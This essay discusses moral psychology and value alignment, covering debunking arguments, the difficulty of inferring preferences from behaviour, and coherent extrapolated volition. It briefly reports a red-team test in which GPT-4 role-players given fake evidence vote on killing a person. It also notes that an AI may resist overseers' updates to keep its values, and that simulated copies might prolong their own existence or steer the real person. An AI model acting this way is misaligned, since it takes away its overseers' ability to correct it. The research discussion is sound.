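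Greene supports the first premise by pointing out that automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them. People may fear snakes because of their ancestors' experience, guns because of their culture's, and hot stoves because of their own. If they had no such experience, reliable instincts would be a "cognitive miracle." He calls a problem unfamiliar when people have too little of all three kinds of experience with it. Likely signs are that the problem results from recent cultural change, or that people disagree about it while agreeing on the facts. His examples include climate change, global poverty and the trolley dilemmas.

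The third premise depends on dual-process theory. Dale and Gawronski point out in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists reject this theory on empirical grounds. Writing alone, Dale disputes the second premise. Greene treats driving a car as an unfamiliar problem for a learner, but learners have usually spent years as passengers and already know how to judge distances and read signs. Almost every problem combines old elements with new ones, and Dale sees no principled way to say how much novelty makes a problem unfamiliar. Brain activity can't provide a threshold either, because the areas involved are not specific to reasoning or emotion, as Klein also argued.

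People also differ in what they have experienced. Climate change may be familiar to a climate scientist's daughter but new to her friend. Dale considers letting each person apply the rule to their own case, but doubts that people know their own minds well enough to do it. He concludes that Greene should abandon the idea of unfamiliarity.

That conclusion seems too strong. Many useful ideas have no sharp boundary, and Greene could say that the less relevant experience people have, the less they should trust their instincts. An AI that knew a person's history might apply this rule better than the person could.

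A more serious difficulty is that experience improves a response only if people find out when they have gone wrong. Someone who touches a hot stove gets burned, but someone who treats a stranger unjustly gets no such reliable signal and may even benefit. Natural selection favored responses that helped people leave descendants, and cultures may keep whatever holds a group together. Thousands of generations of experience with outsiders have left many people suspicious and cruel. Dale notes the related problem, also discussed by Königs, that a mental system can be reliable in practical matters without being reliable about morality.

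### Whether a good reason makes the origin irrelevant

Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, objects that Greene looks for the answer in the wrong place. In one of Greene's examples, siblings Joe and Jane grew up apart, fell in love as adults and take precautions against having children. Many people condemn the relationship. Greene argues that if their disgust evolved to prevent genetic disease, and disease is not a particular risk here, they should stop condemning it unless they have another reason.

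Lott replies that the last condition alone supports the conclusion. If there is a good reason to condemn the couple, such as damage to family relationships, the evolutionary story doesn't refute it. If there is no good reason, people should stop condemning them, whatever the origin of the disgust. Science might prompt someone to ask for a reason, but a person who had never heard of evolution could also ask for one.

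He says the same about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is harder to justify harm you intend than harm you merely foresee. Greene thinks philosophers adopted the doctrine because it summarizes their intuitions. Lott points to a different defence by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Quinn argued that harming a person as a means treats that person as material for your own plans, which is wrong among free and equal people. If this defence succeeds, the doctrine is justified even if it also matches people's automatic responses.

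Lott's objection is convincing when people can state reasons for their judgments, but often they can't. Greene notes that people regularly make judgments that fit the doctrine of double effect without realizing it. Their main evidence that an act is wrong is the intuition itself, so the source of that intuition matters. If you notice that a thermometer reading 30 degrees hangs beside a stove, you should trust the reading less, even though the room may be that hot. You can draw this conclusion only because you already know that heat from a stove is not the same as the temperature of the room. In ethics, the corresponding knowledge is a moral premise about which influences distort judgment.

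Lott accepts that it would be significant to discover that personal force affects our judgments, because most of us would reject its influence. Sackris and Dale go further, arguing that features of the situation and of the person judging affect moral verdicts in ways that show people have little insight into how they reach those verdicts.

### A finding that changes a verdict

Greene's favourite practical example, which he shares with Singer, is global poverty. People feel that they must help someone who is suffering in front of them, but not someone on the other side of the world. According to Greene, his student Jay Musen found that distance alone affects these judgments.

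Suppose Maya believes she would have a duty to ruin a £200 coat to save a drowning child, but has no duty to spend £200 to save a child overseas. An AI gives her pairs of cases that differ only in how far away the child is, with the same cost, chance of success and number of other people who could help. Her answers still change with distance.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Maya judges that she must save the nearby child but need not save the distant one. | Empirical |
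| 2. Her judgments change with distance even when everything else is the same. | Empirical |
| 3. Distance by itself makes no difference to whether she must help. | Normative |
| 4. So in the matched pairs, she should give the same answer for both children. | Follows from 3 |
| 5. She should not let the nearby child drown to save £200. | Normative |
| 6. So she should also spend £200 to save the distant child when the cases match. | Follows from 4 and 5 |
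| 7. The real overseas case matches the drowning case in cost, chance of success and who else could help. | Empirical |
| 8. So she should spend the £200 to save the child overseas. | Follows from 6 and 7 |

The finding in step 2 changes Maya's mind because she had always explained her judgment differently. She thought she was worried about charities wasting money, but the test showed that she gives the same answer when no money is wasted. She then has to defend distance itself as a reason or give up the distinction, and she gives it up.

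Science can show that a judgment depends on a feature, but not that the feature is morally irrelevant, so someone else could accept the same data and reach a different verdict. A person who rejected step 5 could make their judgments consistent by deciding that they need not save either child. A person who rejected step 3 might say that we owe more to people who are physically near us, and would see nothing to correct.

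The AI could try to predict whether Maya would accept steps 3 and 5 after thinking them over, and this empirical prediction might be accurate. But using it to correct her values assumes that what she would accept on reflection should decide the matter, which is another normative premise.

### Evolutionary debunking

Some philosophers use evolution to challenge far more than the trolley judgments. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain these arguments with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief may still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection as the pill, and needs two premises:

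1. Natural selection strongly influenced a certain set of our values. (Empirical)
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth. (Philosophical)

It follows that those values are unjustified, though not that they are false.

Suppose natural selection would have led people to favour their own children with a probability of 0.9, whether or not they have special duties to them. The Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities with and without such duties, is then 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, so the intuition that parents have these duties is no evidence for them. If the probability without such duties were only 0.3, the factor would be 3 and the intuition would be some evidence. But any estimate of that probability has to rest on a philosophical view of how moral truth relates to what evolution favours, because nobody can make the estimate by observing a world in which parents have no special duties.

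Global debunking arguments apply this reasoning to all moral values. Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified. Sharon Street argues that this follows only if moral truths are independent of what people value, and she takes this as a reason to think that moral truths depend on what people value. Local arguments try to discredit only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that evolution undermines egoism but not concern for everyone's welfare, and François Jaquet argued in 2022 that our preference for our own species is discredited by its origin in tribalism.

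Local arguments are more useful for correcting values, but Berker's challenge to Singer and Greene also applies to them. Anyone who wants to discredit favouritism but keep universal concern must explain why evolution corrupted only the first. Showing that universal concern was useless to our ancestors isn't enough, because a belief can be both useless and false.

### What Dale and Saad conclude for alignment

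Dale and Saad point out that debunking arguments could affect even an AI that extrapolates people's wishes, where the target is what people would want and not an independent moral truth. Under better conditions, people might want to revise values that evolution had distorted, which would change the target. Debunking arguments could also influence whose preferences the AI includes. For example, people might initially exclude digital minds, then decide that this was a prejudice inherited from ancestors who never had a chance to cooperate with such minds.

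A completely successful global argument would leave designers with no trustworthy values to give an AI. Dale and Saad consider such arguments the least plausible kind, partly because rejecting an argument may be more reasonable than giving up most of what we believe. But even a weak argument could matter if it made people less confident in some values than in others.

Dale and Saad also worry about what happens when an AI encounters debunking arguments itself. A capable system would probably find them online or work them out, even if its designers had removed them from its training data. An AI that had never encountered one in training might change its values after release. Training an AI to accept good debunking arguments could help, but the AI might learn the wrong lesson. After rejecting prejudice against animals because it comes from tribalism, it might also reject the special importance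 of friends and family. It might also look for arguments against whichever of its values were hardest to satisfy.

An AI also has an unusually strong reason to doubt its own values, because it knows people deliberately put them there. In this respect, it is more like the person who took the pill than we are.

Dale and Saad want AIs to err on the side of changing their values too little, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous AI safe. This is sensible as long as people can correct the AI later. If an AI had kept the common values of 1700 and people could not correct it, it would still be defending slavery.

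They suggest making rash changes less likely with a parliament of AIs that have different moral outlooks and could act only if a large majority or all of them agreed. In their simplest example, three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers give them fake evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The members don't know the person is imaginary. If all three had to agree, a single vote against would prevent the killing.

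The protection depends on how differently the members think. Suppose each would approve the killing in 10% of such tests. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve in only 0.1% of tests. If they tend to fall for the same arguments, as copies of one model might, all three could approve in close to 10%. Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' training data and design as well as their roles, and forbidding discussion before a vote if it leads to groupthink. They accept that the method suits only decisions that can safely wait, which rules out driving on a motorway.

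A parliament that usually does nothing will also tend to leave its existing mistakes in place. Dale and Saad rely on human overseers to correct them by replacing or updating members, but they note that an AI may resist such changes in order to preserve its current values. An AI that holds its values more firmly against bad arguments may also be harder to correct when someone has a good one.

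## Telling values from errors and choosing the conditions of reflection

An AI has to work out what a person's values are before it can ask whether those values deserve trust, and people don't always act on their values. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the hope or may misjudge the odds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle such questions, even if the AI knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

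### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*. Here the reward function covers everything the person wants, including what they have learned to want. The planner turns those wants into actions, and it contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Together,

*π* = *p*(*R*)

where *π* is the person's policy, a complete list of what they would do in each situation. The AI can observe *π* and has to work backwards to *R*.

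Suppose Nora takes an umbrella whenever it rains. The table gives three explanations.

| Explanation | Reward for taking the umbrella | Reward for leaving it | How Nora chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | She picks the action with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | She picks the action with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | She takes the umbrella in the rain, whatever the rewards are |

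All three predict that Nora takes the umbrella, but they imply different kinds of help. An AI might offer the rational Nora a raincoat and hide the anti-rational Nora's umbrella. It would have no reason to do anything for the indifferent Nora.

Watching her for longer doesn't help. If she also buys waterproof boots and runs for shelter, the anti-rational explanation is that she longs to get wet and keeps failing. In general, every planner *p* has an opposite, −*p*, which treats any reward function the way *p* would treat its negative. So

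(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

and the reversed pair matches the person's behaviour in every situation.

The same trick works on the choice rule that neuroscientists use to estimate subjective value, in which the probability of choosing an option depends on *β* times the difference in value. If *β* is 0.1 and the option is worth 20 more than the alternative, the probability is 0.88. If *β* is −0.1 and the option is worth 20 less, the probability is also 0.88. Researchers reasonably assume that *β* is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they value more, but they can't confirm this from the choices alone.

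### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, the strange explanations are very simple, even though the anti-rational Nora sounds more complicated than a woman who likes to stay dry.

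Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Nora's behaviour is a million bits long. Any explanation that predicts her behaviour must be about that long or longer, because a short command that runs the planner on the reward function turns the explanation into her behaviour. Starting from that program, each of the extreme explanations takes only a few more lines:

- For the indifferent Nora, the planner copies the program and every reward is zero.
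- For the rational Nora, the reward is 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the highest reward.
- For the anti-rational Nora, two minus signs reverse the rational version.

Even the rational explanation is a bad one in this form, because it implies that Nora never makes a mistake and that, if she misses her train, she wanted to miss it.

A believable explanation would be that Nora wants to be dry and punctual but underestimates how long journeys take. It would also have to include the size of each error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values needs many details like this, including how much of each is error. If that takes another 1,000 bits, a standard rule that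 halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit will practically exclude it.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about extra length as a conjecture, and someone could invent a programming language in which the believable explanation is short. Their firmer result is that the believable explanation and its exact opposite are about the same length in any reasonable language, so an AI can't use simplicity to tell whether Nora wants to be dry or wet.

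Yet Nora's friends have no trouble with this. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions and hope that an AI given a few simple ones could learn the rest from data.

Researchers could start by programming every known bias into the AI, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the AI would then depend on which biases psychologists happen to have found. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) instead studies whether researchers can get people to express their preferences in ways that fit the model an AI assumes. This could make the AI's inferences more accurate, but a good fit obtained this way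 is not evidence that the model was right about people to begin with.

### Whether brain data break the tie

The result is about behaviour, and looking inside an agent can reveal more. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her cards are excellent, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are so good. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and expect him to win because he seems so confident.

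If Alice were a computer program, her code could settle the matter. One version would estimate her chances from the cards and call if she was likely to win. The other would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call if she was likely to lose. But reading the code would settle it only if the parts do what their names suggest. The parts of a brain aren't labelled by function, so researchers have to work out what each one represents, with all the difficulties of reverse inference.

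Brain data can still make the stranger explanations less plausible. If activity in the vmPFC rises gradually with the value of an option, and damage there changes what people choose, then people are probably not indifferent agents following a fixed list. The anti-rational explanation also seems less likely if the same activity accompanies pleasure and leads people to repeat an action. This assumes that pleasure and repetition indicate what a person wants, which hardly anyone would dispute in ordinary cases. Distinguishing values from errors is much harder in someone who is mostly rational.

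Loss aversion is a good test. People typically give a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as much weight as a gain of the same size. Suppose someone offers Nora a coin toss in which she wins £150 or loses £100. If she counts losses double, the toss is worth

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25

and she refuses. If she counted gains and losses equally, it would be worth 25 and she would accept. Perhaps losses really matter twice as much to Nora, and she is right to refuse. Or perhaps they matter no more than gains, and her planner doubles them by mistake.

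A scan might show a value signal that falls twice as steeply for losses as it rises for gains. This would be evidence that the doubling happens before she chooses, but that is true on both accounts. Measuring her response when she actually loses would be more useful. If losing £100 hurts no more than winning £100 pleases her, she has misjudged her own feelings, and better information would correct her. If it hurts twice as much, her forecast was accurate. Someone would then have to decide whether an AI that manages her savings should spare her the pain or accept it for a higher return.

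In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Yudkowsky treats loss aversion as an inconsistency that extrapolation has to remove, because experimenters can use it to produce circular preferences. For example, Nora ends up with £200 whether she receives £300 and loses £100 or receives £100 and then another £100, but she is less happy in the first case. An AI could make her consistent by counting only the final £200, or by counting her disappointment as part of the outcome, so that the two cases differ. Both methods remove the inconsistency, so the need for consistency does not show that loss aversion is an error.

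### Function and self-correction as standards

A defender of the brain-based approach can reply that biology already has a standard of error. Doctors can call an irregular heartbeat a malfunction without asking about the patient's values, because the heart's function is to pump blood. A valuation might be mistaken in the same sense if the system that produced it malfunctioned.

It is hard to say what the job is. By an evolutionary standard, the job is to help people leave descendants, and using contraception is a malfunction. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a related idea, that many biases were good uses of limited brainpower in the environments where people evolved. They object that this assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for. Loss aversion might even meet the evolutionary standard, because for someone close to starvation, losing a day's food could be fatal, while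 gaining an extra day's food would help only a little. Nora's refusal would then count as healthy even if she regretted it. If the job is instead to get Nora what she wants, the AI has to know what she wants before it can spot a malfunction.

The idea of limited brainpower is more useful for prediction, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend it as a guide to which mistakes people are likely to make. They also argue that rational agents don't have to maximize expected utility, so an AI shouldn't assume that people are making a mistake whenever they don't maximize it.

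People's own corrections are a more promising standard. Suppose an AI shows Nora that if she took the same bet 100 times, her total winnings would average £2,500 and her chance of losing money overall would be less than 2%. If she then says she was silly to refuse, she has identified the error herself. She might still refuse to bet the house she grew up in, however good the odds, because the house means something to her that money doesn't. This standard can therefore treat loss aversion as an error in one case and a value in another, which seems right.

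Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's self-assessments are stable enough. They cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some reversed their opinion after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because correction is supposed to include changing your mind in response to a good argument, and many judgments would probably survive any fair way of asking. An AI could present a case to someone in many ways and rely only on the verdicts that seldom change. Arbital suggests something like this for the person with circular pizza preferences. The AI would work out what the person would ask for after learning about the problem. If the answer depended heavily on how the AI explained the problem,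 the AI would do something simpler, such as letting them pick their own topping.

But a verdict can be stable because all the explanations are biased in the same direction. If they all came from a casino's marketing department, Nora might consistently conclude that she should gamble more. The AI has to identify which explanations are fair before it can rely on her corrections.

The procedure also needs a rule for when her corrections conflict. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* describes a later plan of Armstrong's, in which an AI collects many simple preferences, sorts them by level and combines them from the top down, so that preferences about preferences come before preferences about ordinary things such as food. This rule would put Tomas's wish not to want to dance ahead of his wish to dance. It makes the procedure more definite, but it is another normative assumption.

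### What each condition of CEV leaves open

CEV's four conditions are meant to determine when people's corrections count. According to Arbital, even a term like "know more" seems "complicated and value-laden". Neuroscience could help predict what a person would want under each condition, but only after someone had described the condition in much more detail.

**Knew more.** Some knowledge comes from experience, and the order of experiences can matter. Suppose someone goes sailing twice, once on a glorious day worth 10 and once while seasick, which is worth 0. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 0, the glorious day raises the value of sailing to 5 and the seasick day lowers it to 2.5. In the opposite order, the value stays at 0 and then rises to 5. Even if good and bad days alternate for years, the value is about 6.7 after each good day and 3.3 after each bad one, so it still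 depends on which came last. But if the learning rate falls from 1 on the first trip to 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, the value is the average of all the trips, and the order makes no difference.

Neuroscientists could find out which kind of learning a person uses for which kind of experience, and so predict when order matters. Where it does, someone has to choose an order or average over several. Someone also has to choose the experiences. Yudkowsky notes in his comment that he would think heroin was a great idea if he were addicted to it, and that this is no reason to give him any. He would have his current values judge the predicted experience, without letting the predicted craving count directly. That rule works well for heroin, but it might lead someone who had never wanted children to dismiss the love they would feel for them.

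**Thought faster.** Models in which evidence builds up to a threshold can predict how a decision changes when a person takes longer over it, but they can't determine how much time is enough when no answer is known to be correct. Yudkowsky imagines asking Fred, here a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, how to program an AI. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer would depend on the course his life took. The present Fred might not recognize himself in any of the people he could become.

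Yudkowsky's partial solution measures how far an extrapolation has gone by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. The further it has gone, the less the AI should rely on it, especially as a reason to act rather than refrain. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This rule is cautious, but somebody still has to decide how quickly an extrapolation's influence should fade.

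**Were more the people we wished we were.** Research on self-control might predict whether a smoker's craving would fade after a year without cigarettes. It would not show whether the extrapolation should start from the smoker's wish to be free of the craving or from the craving itself.

The values people would have if they "had grown up farther together" depend on the company, because other people influence what we like. Someone who spends the extra years in a monastery may end up with different values from someone who spends them at a university. Yudkowsky suggests leaving out some social influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show. Most people would agree about that example, but leaving it out is a judgment about which influences are good.

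Yudkowsky answers the charge that the designers are making all these choices by saying that the extrapolation should also be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The AI would therefore ask whether Fred wants a desire to count before counting it. But if it asks Fred as he is now, his present confusions affect the result, and if it asks an improved Fred, someone has already chosen the improvements. More than one procedure might also produce a Fred who endorses it. A Fred who spent his extra years studying scripture might recommend scripture, while one who spent them in a laboratory might recommend experiments.

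Arbital gives a better defence: people can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about its result. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can both accept an experiment to settle it. Similarly, political opponents might all agree that more knowledge is better than less. This defence probably works for parts of CEV, but agreement is harder on whose company people should keep while reflecting and when they should stop.

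### Objections to full-information theories

Long before anyone proposed CEV, philosophers discussed similar problems with full-information theories, according to which what is good for you is what you would want if you fully understood your options. One early difficulty is that a fully informed person would already know when a film starts and so wouldn't want to look it up, even though looking it up would be good for you. Several philosophers therefore treated the fully informed self as an adviser, so that what is good for you is what that self would want you to do in your actual situation.

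Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable, and Muehlhauser and Williamson apply four of his objections to CEV.

- **Too many voices.** Your ideal self at 30 may give different advice from your ideal self at 60, and picking one of them seems arbitrary.
- **Amnesia and memory.** You can understand some lives only by living them, and living one may stop you from experiencing another properly. For example, nobody who has already kissed many people can experience a first kiss. Your ideal self might live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life after a thousand others may be very unlike living it, so the final judgment could still be unfair.
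- **Madness.** Going through all this might drive your ideal self insane.
- **Better off dead.** After experiencing something close to perfection, your ideal self might see your ordinary life the way you would see life after severe brain damage, and advise you to die.

Connie Rosati published two more objections in 1995. According to Norlin's 1995 review of her article, she gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. The woman's ideal advisor needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, but she has none, so the advice may mean no more to her than a chocolate-lover's recommendation means to someone who hates chocolate. Rosati also doubts that such an advisor could exist. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity, the advisor would have to change character so completely that it would have no character of its own on which to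 base a preference between them.

Some replies lower the requirements on the ideal self. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if the advisor knows everything about the options, and that Rosati might accept an advisor who knew everything the woman herself was capable of knowing. Gwern, in the forum post *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs Sobel's argument and attributes much of its force to the requirement that the method never make a mistake. People compare lives imperfectly all the time, and some pairs of lives may have no correct ranking. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, the advisor's empathy has some connection with what she cares about.

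Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that CEV is in a stronger position than the philosophical theories because it is only a way for an AI to find out roughly what is good for people, while the theories define what is good for people and so must give plausible answers in every case. They consider a form of CEV, based on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the AI simulates many versions of a person who have developed along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament that reaches decisions by voting and trading, and no member has to live more than one life or lose any memories.

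Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge several remaining problems. No member can compare its own life with all the others, and if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, a random selection would produce a mad parliament. The bargaining rules also matter. Arbital describes a danger in one version, where a random member becomes dictator if the members fail to agree. If 1% of members want to create an outcome 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good, the average result of a random dictator is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. The others would therefore do better to give up everything they want in return for a promise of no harm.

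Muehlhauser and Williamson leave the fourth objection open, but Yudkowsky thinks it comes from loss aversion. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 20 and the ideal self's life is worth 100. The ordinary life is a loss of 80 compared with the ideal one, which feels like 160 if losses count double. Without loss aversion, the ideal self would see a life worth 20 and have no reason to recommend death. But this reply assumes that loss aversion is an error.

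### Whether the conditions need an independent answer

Calling CEV a way of finding out what is good for people raises the question of what makes its answer correct. The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that idealization makes sense only if there is an independent truth to discover. We have reason to replace a watch's battery only because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. Likewise, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, it is unclear why anyone should improve those desires first.

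Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends idealization against Enoch, although he had attacked full-information theories himself. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have the person cleanse their palate between flavours and change the order of the tastings. These precautions give the person a more accurate idea of each flavour, so they make sense even though nobody knows the winner in advance and only the person's own liking determines it. Similarly, if you want something only because you have a false idea of it, there is a sense in which you don't really want it.

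Sobel's defence works well for false beliefs, such as Fred's belief that the diamond is in box A, but it gives less support to the rest of CEV. Giving someone a kinder character or different companions changes the person tasting the ice cream, not just their information about it. The order of experiences is also easier to deal with in a tasting, because a spoonful of vanilla leaves the taster much as they were, while a first marriage or a war changes a person in ways that can't be reversed before they judge the next experience.

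Carlsmith (2021, *On the limits of idealized values*) thinks people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and must create themselves instead. If he is right, some of the questions an AI puts to an idealized Nora may have no answer until the real Nora decides.

### Simulating the reflection

An AI might avoid some of this theory by running a detailed simulation of a person's brain, such as Nora's, and letting the simulated person do the reflecting. The simulated Nora would separate her values from her errors, so the AI would not have to. Neuroscience would still have to supply an accurate model of her brain, but not an explanation of how the brain represents value.

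Simulation would also allow experiments that are impossible with a real person, who can't forget an argument and hear it again for the first time. The AI could run 1,000 copies of Nora and give each one the same arguments in a different order. If 970 reached the same conclusion, the order would hardly matter. If they split 520 to 480, the AI shouldn't rely on the result. But someone would still have to choose the arguments, the people around the copies and how long they reflect. An accurate copy would also start with all of Nora's biases.

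The copies might also stop representing her. A commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay suggests that members of a simulated parliament could keep debating just to stay in existence, or advise the real person to become more like them. And if the copies are conscious, they are people whose interests matter. A thousand copies that reflect for ten years each would live 10,000 years between them, and switching them off might be mass killing. Yudkowsky therefore wants the model to be abstract enough not to create a person, but he admits he doesn't know how to model someone's values about conscious experience without making the model conscious.

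### From facts to values

Some philosophers would say that the whole project rests on a mistake, however well it handles these details. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, accuse much alignment research of neglecting the naturalistic fallacy, which they define as drawing a moral conclusion from premises that contain no moral claim, such as "Few people tell the truth, so lying is ethical." They call an AI mimetic if it copies people's behaviour or opinions, and anchored if it follows moral principles. A mimetic AI would be only as honest as the average person, while an anchored one could be honest even if most people were not. They describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. This worked well among considerate people, but on a crowded New York street the wheelchair might have learned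 to jostle.

Kim and colleagues accept that adding a moral premise, such as "machines ought to have our values", makes the argument valid, but they think this premise is bad. Most people cheat a little, and people don't want other humans, let alone machines, to have all the values they observe in one another.

This is a good objection to copying people as they are. It is much weaker against CEV, whose premise is that an AI should act on what people would want under better conditions. That premise excludes much of the cheating and jostling, at least if people would disown them on reflection. CEV therefore doesn't commit the fallacy as long as its defenders state the premise openly and argue for it. Berker's objection to Greene is similar, since he also asks where the moral premise comes from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought".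 No facts about what Nora does imply what she ought to get without an assumption about how her wants relate to her behaviour.

Kim and colleagues prefer to anchor an AI in principles they derive from logic. Suppose you steal a watch from a shop because you want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install better security and you couldn't get away with it. Your reasons undermine themselves when applied to everyone, so the theft is wrong. The argument doesn't rely on moral intuitions, but it needs the premise that reasons must pass this test, which is itself a claim about ethics.

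Facts still matter a great deal in their approach. In some places, drivers may push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, because other drivers expect it and make room. An AI has to know this custom to tell whether pushing in is wrong, but it does not have to treat the custom as a moral principle. It could use brain data in the same way. How much a £100 loss hurts Nora is relevant to a principle about her welfare, whether or not that principle came from studying her brain.
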